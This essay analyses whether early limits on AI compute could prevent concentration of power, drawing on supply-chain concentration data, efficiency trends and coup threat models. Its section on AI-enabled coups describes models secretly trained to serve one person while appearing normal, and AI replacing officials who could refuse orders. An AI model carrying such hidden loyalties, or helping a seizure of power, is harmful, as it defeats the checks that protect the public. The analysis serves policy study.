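# Can early limits on AI compute or capabilities prevent a later concentration of power?

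## What is early restraint, and what is it meant to prevent?

Early restraint means limiting AI computing power or capabilities before any company, state or group holds power that others cannot reverse. Its advocates fear that advanced AI will give a few people irreversible control over decisions that many others can contest today. They want limits now, while legislatures, competitors and foreign governments are still strong enough to impose them. Critics answer that such limits would wear off, shelter the companies already in the lead, create a new central authority or provoke a war. The dispute draws on older thinking about how to regulate new technologies and about states that act against a rising rival.

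### Compute, training and the frontier

Developers build most current AI systems through training, in which an algorithm processes a very large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. After training, the developer deploys the model, and each answer to a user takes further computation, called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute. Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

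Of the three, compute is the most predictably related to what a model can do. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They have found "scaling laws", by which a model's score on its training task improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow, though particular skills are harder to forecast. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years to early 2024, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers kept up the pace mainly by spending more to buy more chips. Few organisations can afford that. A frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains the most capable models of its time.

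However, most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. Older estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, cited by Sastry and colleagues, put this use, called inference, at 60 to 90 per cent of AI computing. A developer with millions of customers therefore owns or rents a large stock of chips that it could at least partly switch to research. Whoever sets a limit has to specify whether it covers all of these chips or only those used to make models stronger.

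### Why chips are easier to limit than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating compute rather than the other inputs.

Large clusters are detectable. One with 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a heavy power connection. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can disconnect other users, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded a file or read a paper can easily pass it on, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The United States government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Chips are quantifiable too, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for measuring a research team's talent.

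The last property is the small number of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each step of production. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and one company supplies about 86 per cent of the finished AI accelerators. A government with influence over a handful of firms can affect nearly every large AI project in the world.

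These properties have limits. Some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and a satellite picture of a building does not show what its chips are computing. Better algorithms and hardware also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after a training run of under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Limits on compute would miss a dangerous specialised model of that size. This matters less for concentration of power than for biological weapons, for example, because power over rivals depends on being ahead of them, and Heim and colleagues expect a few developers with the most compute to keep building the strongest models as long as extra compute keeps improving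 them. Several people who co-wrote the larger study worked at OpenAI, a frontier developer, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or states gain control over decisions that many others could previously contest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a wider definition of power centralisation, which also includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. Inequality and concentrated power often occur together, but voters in a very unequal country may still be able to remove their government.

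Power can become concentrated among companies, among states, or within a state. One developer might supply the AI systems that most other businesses depend on and decide which of them may use the best ones. One country might control nearly all advanced chips and extract concessions from every government that needs them. A president who commands automated police and military systems might cancel an election without needing soldiers, who could refuse the order.

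Progress on one of these can look like failure on another, as Akimitsu's figures show. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Frontier models scored only about 490 in 2025 when counted by the organisation that released them, which suggests a healthy, competitive market. When they are counted by country, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, with the United States and China forming a near-duopoly.

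The low score for companies calls for caution because it counts releases, so a minor model weighs as much as the strongest one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims, by contrast, that five companies already control the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that other products rely on. Both could be true if many organisations release models while a few stay well ahead.

Power can also become concentrated within a state, which no market index measures. The worry is that people would lose the ability to block a project by refusing to work on it. Large projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workforces would remove the need to persuade so many people that a project is acceptable, and that a small group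 could then seize a government with little or no human help. The group could start outside government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies that build advanced cyberweapons and intelligence tools for their own internal use, without the checks that apply to states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes the "self-coup", in which people already in office use automated forces to stay there. This could happen even in a country with a dozen competing AI companies.

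Measures meant to prevent one concentration of power can also create another. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a foreign country may centralise power in the countries and organisations that keep their access. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical scenario in which the United States merges its AI projects under one council to stay ahead of China, and the leading company's executives gradually come to steer the council.

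None of this is permanent power yet. Concentrated power becomes entrenched when it can resist the laws, rivals or voters that might reduce it, and a prediction of entrenchment needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

### What restraint could look like, and whom it would bind

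Proposals for a slowdown, and measures already in force, combine a fairly small set of tools.

| Form of restraint | What it limits | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | The FLOP in any single training run | Developers rich enough to exceed it, in the countries that adopt it |
| Cap on capability research | The share of a developer's compute that goes into making models more capable | Developers with large stocks of chips; their service to customers continues |
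| Limit on chip production | The number or type of chips that factories make | Chipmakers and their suppliers, and through them every buyer |
| Limit on chip exports | Sales of chips or chipmaking equipment abroad | Sellers in law, foreign buyers in effect; developers at home stay free |
| Waiting period | The time before the next training run or release | Every developer under the rule, and first of all the one that is ready to move |
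| Ban above a capability level | Models that pass a set test of ability | Any developer that nears the level, however little compute it uses |
| Sabotage | A rival's chips, data centres or models | The rival, without its consent |

Export limits have the longest record. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and the equipment for making them, and it revised the rules a year later. Rules based on training compute have so far more often triggered obligations than capped the compute developers may use. An American executive order of October 2023, which a later administration revoked, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations but left them free to proceed. Heim and colleagues also describe tools that nobody has yet built, such as chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others,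 which would make them hard to combine for a giant training run.

A cap on capability research is harder to inspect than a ceiling because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments. Heim and colleagues note that the two uses leave different traces, since serving customers requires constant internet traffic while training mostly reads data stored on site. A developer that used its own models to do research could blur that difference.

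Except for sabotage, which needs neither law nor consent, every measure in the table needs a government with authority over the people concerned or an agreement between governments. That requirement determines which kind of concentration a measure can address. A national ceiling restrains companies at home but not a foreign state, and an export limit does roughly the reverse. If either measure exempts the government's own AI programme, the danger of a takeover from inside the state stays the same or grows.

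### The timing problem

The standard account of why timing matters comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, society must know that they exist or will exist and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom occur together. Early on, society could change the technology easily but does not know which harms to avoid. By the time it does know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

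His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design or use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time these harms were obvious, roads, suburbs, jobs and whole industries depended on cars as they were. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that late changes are also politically difficult because people who profit from a technology band together to defend it.

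The late stage of the dilemma is harsher for AI than it was for cars, where late control was expensive. The harm feared from concentrated power is the loss of the ability to correct it, since the people a late law would restrain might by then be able to ignore or rewrite that law.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at an early stage, so he advised keeping several options open and choosing whatever would be easy to correct if it proved mistaken, rather than early bans. By that standard, an open race towards irreversible power is about the worst choice available, but a restraint that nobody can lift is also a poor one. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found Collingridge's advice incomplete. Flexibility takes money and time, and without some forecast of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, nobody can tell how much flexibility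 is worth having. Croy argued that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so partial forecasts are possible and useful. That seems right for AI, because researchers can measure the chip supply chain today even though they can only guess at the political consequences.

Regulators have often done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often did catch up with technology. Countries cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Nuclear power and civil aviation became safe partly because a limited number of competent organisations ran them and engineers could build in several layers of protection. But the article counts late control as a success only where nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in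 the meantime. It also finds that regulators do worst with certain kinds of risk, including those that depend on political reactions and those from technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. AI's effect on power belongs with these hard cases, although the chips and data centres look more like nuclear reactors because they are few and large.

### What the argument for acting early has to show

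The case for early restraint needs three claims to hold together: lasting concentration is likely if nobody acts, later action would fail, and early action would work. A little notation shows how they depend on one another. Let *p* be the probability of lasting concentration if nobody acts, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the chance that acting early averts it, and *l* the chance that waiting and acting later averts it. Early restraint is then worth its cost *C* when

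*p* × (*e* − *l*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 per cent and early action would succeed half the time. If later action would succeed 40 per cent of the time, acting early instead of waiting reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points. If later action would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, the reduction is 8 points. Even a large *H* does not justify acting early if waiting would work equally well. *C* must include lost medical and economic benefits, and any power the restraint gives to regulators or protected companies.

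Informed people disagree about each claim. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but it also describes how power might stay spread out, for example if commercial competition is strong or if a burst of AI-driven research slows and lets followers catch up. On later action, it warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient, but notes that most of today's powerful people have an interest in stopping a rival from taking everything. On whether early action would work, Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but list the centralisation of power among the risks of doing so. Heim and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and leave the rest to ordinary penalties after the fact. A loss of political control would qualify if it really were permanent.

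When the feared power is another state, no common government can impose the limit, and the terms used come from the theory of war. Preventive action means acting against a rival because one expects it to become stronger later, with no attack imminent. Wrecking a rival's data centre because of what its owner might control in five years would be an example. Pre-emption means striking first because one believes an attack is imminent. Deterrence means stopping an action by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit, such as threatening to wreck the data centre if a bid for dominance goes ahead. Deterrence is the core of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would hold back one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

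## How could a lead in AI turn into lasting power?

A lead in technology normally fades as rivals hire the leader's engineers, study its products and catch up. A lead in AI could become lasting power only if it grew faster than rivals could close it, or if its holder used it to stop them from trying. Economists and political scientists have described several ways this might happen. Some would strengthen a company, others a state or a small group inside it, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

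### The cost of staying at the frontier

Training a model is a large one-off expense, while each answer it later gives costs little. A developer's average cost therefore falls as it serves more customers, which economists call economies of scale. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) add that the same model can edit text, check computer code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

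Rising training costs could leave room for very few developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over fifteen years. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, and that over the model's life customers across the whole market pay developers a total of $10 billion more than it costs to serve them. At most ten developers can then recover their training costs. If training costs triple each year and the market stays the same size, a model costs $9 billion to train two years later and only one developer can break even. If the market also triples each year, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

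Data and talent also help leading companies stay ahead, though less strongly. About 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024, while Google and Meta could still train on material from their own platforms. Developers can partly make up for missing data by training on text that other models generate, but this takes more compute, which helps companies that already have the chips. Researchers also prefer employers with large computing clusters and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

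But these barriers did not keep out xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three of a widely used public leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. The example does not fully support this, because hardly anyone else has Musk's money or owns a social network to draw data from.

### Revenue, customers and suppliers

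A lead might also generate the money needed to maintain it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract more customers, and those customers' payments fund the next generation of data centres. A developer that falls behind loses customers and then cannot afford the chips it needs to recover.

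Korinek and Vipra describe how many online platform companies competed at a loss for years, until most gave up and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Economists say that such a market "tips". AI also has high fixed costs, and users are often slow to leave a product they have settled on. But network effects, one of the strongest forces behind the platforms, are much weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User data helps to improve models, but it is not the main source of better quality. If each extra batch of data adds less than the one before, a smaller rival may also gain more from new users than the leader does.

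The revenue loop also requires profit. In late 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, so investors rather than customers were paying for the next round of training. Investors can back a challenger as easily as a leader. The loop would become much stronger if one developer could raise its prices without losing its customers.

A company that controls something its rivals need can hold them back without having a better model. Economists call this foreclosure. Korinek and Vipra give the example of Microsoft, which was developing models to compete with OpenAI's and could have used its position as OpenAI's then-exclusive cloud provider against it. In 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors not fund its rivals. Microsoft also hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a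 $650 million licensing deal. Competition authorities took an interest because the deal resembled a takeover.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead in AI could also grow in a way that, unlike the mechanisms above, has no counterpart in older industries. If a developer's best model helps its researchers build the next one, having a better model speeds up later progress, and the leader may pull away. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop". In 2024, Google reported that AI was already writing more than a quarter of its new code. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with no human input.

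A small calculation shows why this worries people even when the leader is only a few months ahead. If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

If capability doubles every four months, a leader is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as a follower six months behind. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

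The gap opens over several months. Suppose the leader's AI becomes able to speed up research, which cuts the leader's doubling time from four months to one. The follower needs another six months to reach that point. During those months the leader doubles six times, and its advantage grows from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 64. The follower then speeds up too, and the ratio stays at 64 for as long as both keep the same pace. The follower has kept improving and is still six months behind, but the same lag now leaves it at a much larger disadvantage, so a lag that looks harmless today might not stay harmless.

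Each number in the example is open to dispute. Korinek and Vipra expect the leader to pull away only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. If the easy discoveries run out and the doubling time returns to four months, the ratio eventually falls back to 2.8. The lag may also shrink. A follower that copies published methods, hires the leader's staff or steals its models might trail by two months instead of six. The leader would then be only four times ahead, even with monthly doublings. To hold the ratio at 2.8, the follower would have to stay within six weeks of the leader. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on secrecy. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition has since put an end to this.

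It is also unclear what a 64-fold lead would allow anyone to do. The figure could refer to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Having 64 times as much effective compute does not make a company 64 times as persuasive or an army 64 times as strong. Factories, laboratories and weapons take time to build, and a follower could keep those for a while even as it fell further behind in software.

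### From market power to political power

A dominant company could also protect itself by influencing the people who write the rules. According to Akimitsu's summary, the economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can more easily gain political influence and has more reason to seek it. A company with monopoly profits can spend more on lobbying and election campaigns than one in a competitive market, and it has more to lose from a new law. If its spending wins rules that keep rivals out, those rules protect its monopoly profits.

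Passing a reform may not break this loop. Akimitsu also cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2008), in which an elite that loses formal privileges invests more in informal influence, which weakens the reform's effect. By that logic, a legislature could pass limits on an AI company that are then poorly enforced.

AI might make people dependent on a company in ways that money alone could not. Marciniak says large technology companies exercise "private governance" when their contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people have to live with. For example, a company can decide which research its model will assist with, or suspend an account without explanation. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. A government could become dependent too.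 If a tax office ran on one company's model and had lost its own expertise, ministers would find it hard to seriously threaten that company.

Outside scrutiny may weaken at the same time. Marciniak points out that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to check a developer's claims about its best systems. Many people who could check them now work in industry. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs who joined companies rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

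A good deal of economic theory supports this mechanism, but it seems unlikely to produce permanent power by itself. Large companies lobby against one another. Governments can still tax them, break them up or take them over, and companies have no police force with which to resist. Market power could plausibly delay a government response for several years, which may be enough to make power permanent if one of the faster mechanisms is at work in the meantime.

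### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A coup that depends on people is risky because its organisers cannot know in advance which soldiers will refuse an order and which clerks will leak the plan or work slowly.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each person a plot needs has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so is less than 1 per cent if the plot needs 100 people, 36 per cent if it needs 20, and 86 per cent if it needs three. Real conspirators choose loyal people, and one person's refusal often encourages others, so the true figures would differ. Still, it is hard to dispute that a plot is safer from refusal and exposure when it needs fewer people. If AI systems could do the work of 97 of the 100 people, only three participants would be left who could refuse or expose the plot.

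*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a lead in AI could turn into lasting power. In the most open, a head of state or a company's chief executive replaces staff, who also answered to the law, with AI systems that follow only that leader's orders. A more hidden way is through secret loyalties. Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve that person's interests while appearing to behave normally, and the model passes the loyalty on when it helps build its successors or the systems an army buys. The third is exclusive access, where a few people keep to themselves a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

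Exclusive access to advanced AI probably gives more power when the lead is larger. Courts and opposition parties might still be able to use a follower's model that is 2.8 times behind to detect a cyberattack or expose a plan. That model would probably be much less useful against one 64 times ahead. But a government wouldn't need such a lead to replace staff with obedient AI systems. It could use ordinary commercial models once they were good enough.

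It is uncertain how soon AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, and the timing differs between office work and military force. An AI system can draft orders, sort records and watch cameras without a body. Holding a city against its inhabitants takes people or robots on the streets, and a ruler who still needs several thousand soldiers has to worry about what they will do. This check on power could therefore weaken first in intelligence, surveillance and administration.

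Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, so automation might preserve or even strengthen the check. A model that refused every time would be harder to bribe or frighten than a human official. But one person who controlled the training could remove this protection from every copy at once, whereas changing how a whole civil service behaves would take much longer.

### Would a large lead be decisive?

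The most extreme claim about states is that the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival by force, the leader would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's weapons before the rival could launch them.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the usual suggestions for how AI might lead to lasting power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The suggestions include a cyberattack that disarms the enemy, sensors that reveal where its missiles are, and systems that out-think human commanders. The essay suggests that brilliance decides wars less often than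 people assume, and it also discusses the limits of speed on a modern battlefield.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview with 80,000 Hours, gives a more specific objection. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a hypothetical arsenal of 1,000 warheads would still leave 50, enough to destroy many cities. Cyberattacks face a similar problem, because some states have systems designed to retaliate even after an attacker has disabled their command networks. Most leaders would want certainty before attacking, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who study technology and security, do not think that AI can provide it. Lalwani adds in the interview that doubt about success, as well as fear of punishment, can deter an attacker.

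They also note that the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, partly for ethical and political reasons. This is weaker evidence because it concerns one government on one occasion. A later leader might behave differently, especially one who expected a rival to take the same opportunity first.

The argument from surviving warheads is strong against a lead of the present kind but less secure if progress becomes very fast. Rivals normally answer a new threat with countermeasures, such as moving missiles more often, disconnecting control systems from networks or stealing the technology, and these take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid advance could leave adversaries too little time to adapt and open a dangerous period of vulnerability, though they think the leader would still face constraints that people underrate. The six-month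 lag in the earlier example may be tolerable when capability doubles every four months, but it is a long time to wait for a countermeasure if the attacker's capability doubles every month.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in such claims. She mainly criticizes the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could open the way to a disarming strike, which comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), who include the political scientist James Fearon, consider but do not settle whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people. The second outcome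 would spread power rather than concentrate it, which is dangerous in a different way.

The protection offered by nuclear retaliation is also limited to states that have nuclear weapons and the allies for whom they would really fight. Even between those states, Winter-Levy told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, deterrence certainly does not end coercion. A leading state could refuse to sell chips or models, or could outgrow its rivals economically, without justifying a nuclear response. A nuclear arsenal doesn't help citizens against their own government or customers against a monopoly either. The case against decisive advantage is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would allow world conquest, and it does little to rule out other routes to concentrated power.

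### Which parts of AI are already concentrated?

The best set of figures comes from Akimitsu, who scored each layer of the supply chain as of July 2026 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A market that scores above 1,800 is considered highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
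|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
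| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators. The minimum in the table is the square of the leading firm's share.

Concentration increases from the services people use to the materials and machines behind them. Models and cloud services, which get most of regulators' attention, fall below the threshold, while everything listed under them in the table exceeds it.

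The two low scores are imperfect measures. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many different models. Its customers can switch models easily, so they are probably less loyal than people who pay for a single chatbot. The figure for cloud computing uses revenue as a stand-in for each company's installed computing capacity, and it covers far more than AI. The three largest cloud firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American, so the same market would score at least 3,969 if it were counted by country.

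Ownership links also complicate the count. At the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI models and Microsoft had 30 per cent, but Microsoft was selling OpenAI's technology. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the index if counted as two suppliers and 4,761 if counted as one. Marciniak argues more generally that customers may have several models to choose from and still depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

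Still, there is substantial evidence that developers are competing. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, models from 16 developers outperformed the original GPT-4 on the public leaderboard. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, and Google took it from OpenAI that August before OpenAI won it back with an update. In less than twenty months, OpenAI also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent, which a company with secure market power would have had little reason to do.

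Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder still to hold a lead. Meta's Llama 3.1 was free to download under a licence that excluded only the very largest companies. In November 2024 it scored 73 points below the best closed model on the leaderboard, which means users would prefer the closed model's answer about 60 per cent of the time. Llama also outscored the original GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, so the public had a better model for free within twenty months at most. By July 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, by Akimitsu's figures, against 33 per cent for models from American developers. Price also affects what people choose, so these shares do not prove that the open models were equally capable, but a closed developer could not easily have cut those users off.

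Model-making is more concentrated among countries, but no single country dominates it. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, and American organisations released 68. The sharp rise in the country index for 2026 is based on only 23 models and may not last.

A single actor can already use the physical layers of the AI supply chain to stop others from working. China placed gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China then rose sharply. Akimitsu argues that supply matters more than price. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so manufacturers could afford to pay far more for it, but they cannot make the chip without it.

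Even this power may not be permanent. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which is found in many countries, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore-processing plants could yield five times current gallium production if their owners installed the equipment to extract it. Companies in Germany and Hungary stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and new producers have reason to fear being undercut too. Governments can counter that risk by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price, although new plants take time to build.

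The strongest positions in the supply chain also belong to different countries. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and the gallium comes from China. Several governments can therefore interrupt AI development, but none controls every step. A state that wanted lasting control would have to develop the missing steps itself or gain enough influence over the governments that have them.

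## How long does a limit on compute hold capabilities down?

Several governments control a step in the supply of AI chips and could use it to hold back AI development. The effect would partly wear off, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the chips they have. A ceiling on training compute that binds tightly this year may matter much less in three years. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, partly because researchers were measuring different things.

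### How better algorithms erode a fixed ceiling

Better algorithms raise a developer's effective compute without any new chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures efficiency by the training compute that a given capability requires. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, it in effect doubles the compute a developer already has. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, which may account for much of the gain.

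Suppose a law caps every training run at *C* operations, and efficiency rises by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a run at the ceiling achieves as much as a run of

*C* × *r*^*t*

operations would have achieved at the start. It therefore matches a run *m* times larger after ln *m* / ln *r* years. Published estimates of *r* range from about 3 to about 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a capped run matches one ten times larger | Where a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to be after two years to hold effective compute steady |
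|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

A regulator could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, as the last column shows, but each cut extends the rule to organisations that were previously too small to be covered. A limit that at first applied to a few rich companies could eventually cover much of ordinary computing.

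Even a fixed ceiling on compute delays progress, because without it developers would be adding chips as well as improving algorithms. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without the ceiling and threefold with it. Three years under the ceiling then yield a 27-fold gain, which developers without the ceiling would have reached in about 1.3 years, so the delay is about 1.7 years. If efficiency instead rises 16-fold a year, the delay after the same three years is only one year.

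### Where the estimates come from

The lowest rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models on standard bodies of text, where a model does well if it predicts the next word accurately. They then fitted an equation in which error falls as models and datasets grow, and in which models and datasets of a given size achieve lower error each year. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

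Predicting text is an indirect measure of what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, instead puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, where a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores about 50 per cent on it. The paper's main method gives an efficiency gain of about six times a year, but Epoch AI reports confidence intervals from 2 to 50 times, depending on the family of models. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra compute, the method relied on just 12 of Meta's Llama models.

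The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also write plans for halting AI development. The team looked at how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. The team's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

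For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the method is sensitive to unusual models. At one capability level it implies an improvement of 30,000 times a year. This is partly because Grok 3 reached that level with a huge amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, although algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Without Grok 3 the figure is still above 3,000, based on a handful of models from a period of about seven months. According to a discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, removing Grok 3 and one large Llama model lowers the average to 44 but leaves the median at 16, which makes the median the safer figure.

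Which rate applies depends on whether anyone is still training models above the ceiling. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, hire its staff, or learn from its success that a method works. If a ceiling applied everywhere, nobody could train the larger model that followers would learn from, so a slower rate, perhaps a factor of 3 to 10 a year, seems more appropriate. If one country imposes the ceiling and others carry on, that country's developers can learn from foreign models, and the catch-up rate is the better guide.

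Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. A training run at the cap would match a run ten times larger done today after 3.3 years at the slowest rate in that range, or after seven months at the fastest. A policy that depends on the cap holding capabilities down for five years is therefore hard to defend.

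### Does a ceiling also slow the search for better algorithms?

All of these rates come from a period when training runs were growing very quickly. A ceiling would stop that growth, and some of the efficiency gains might stop with it.

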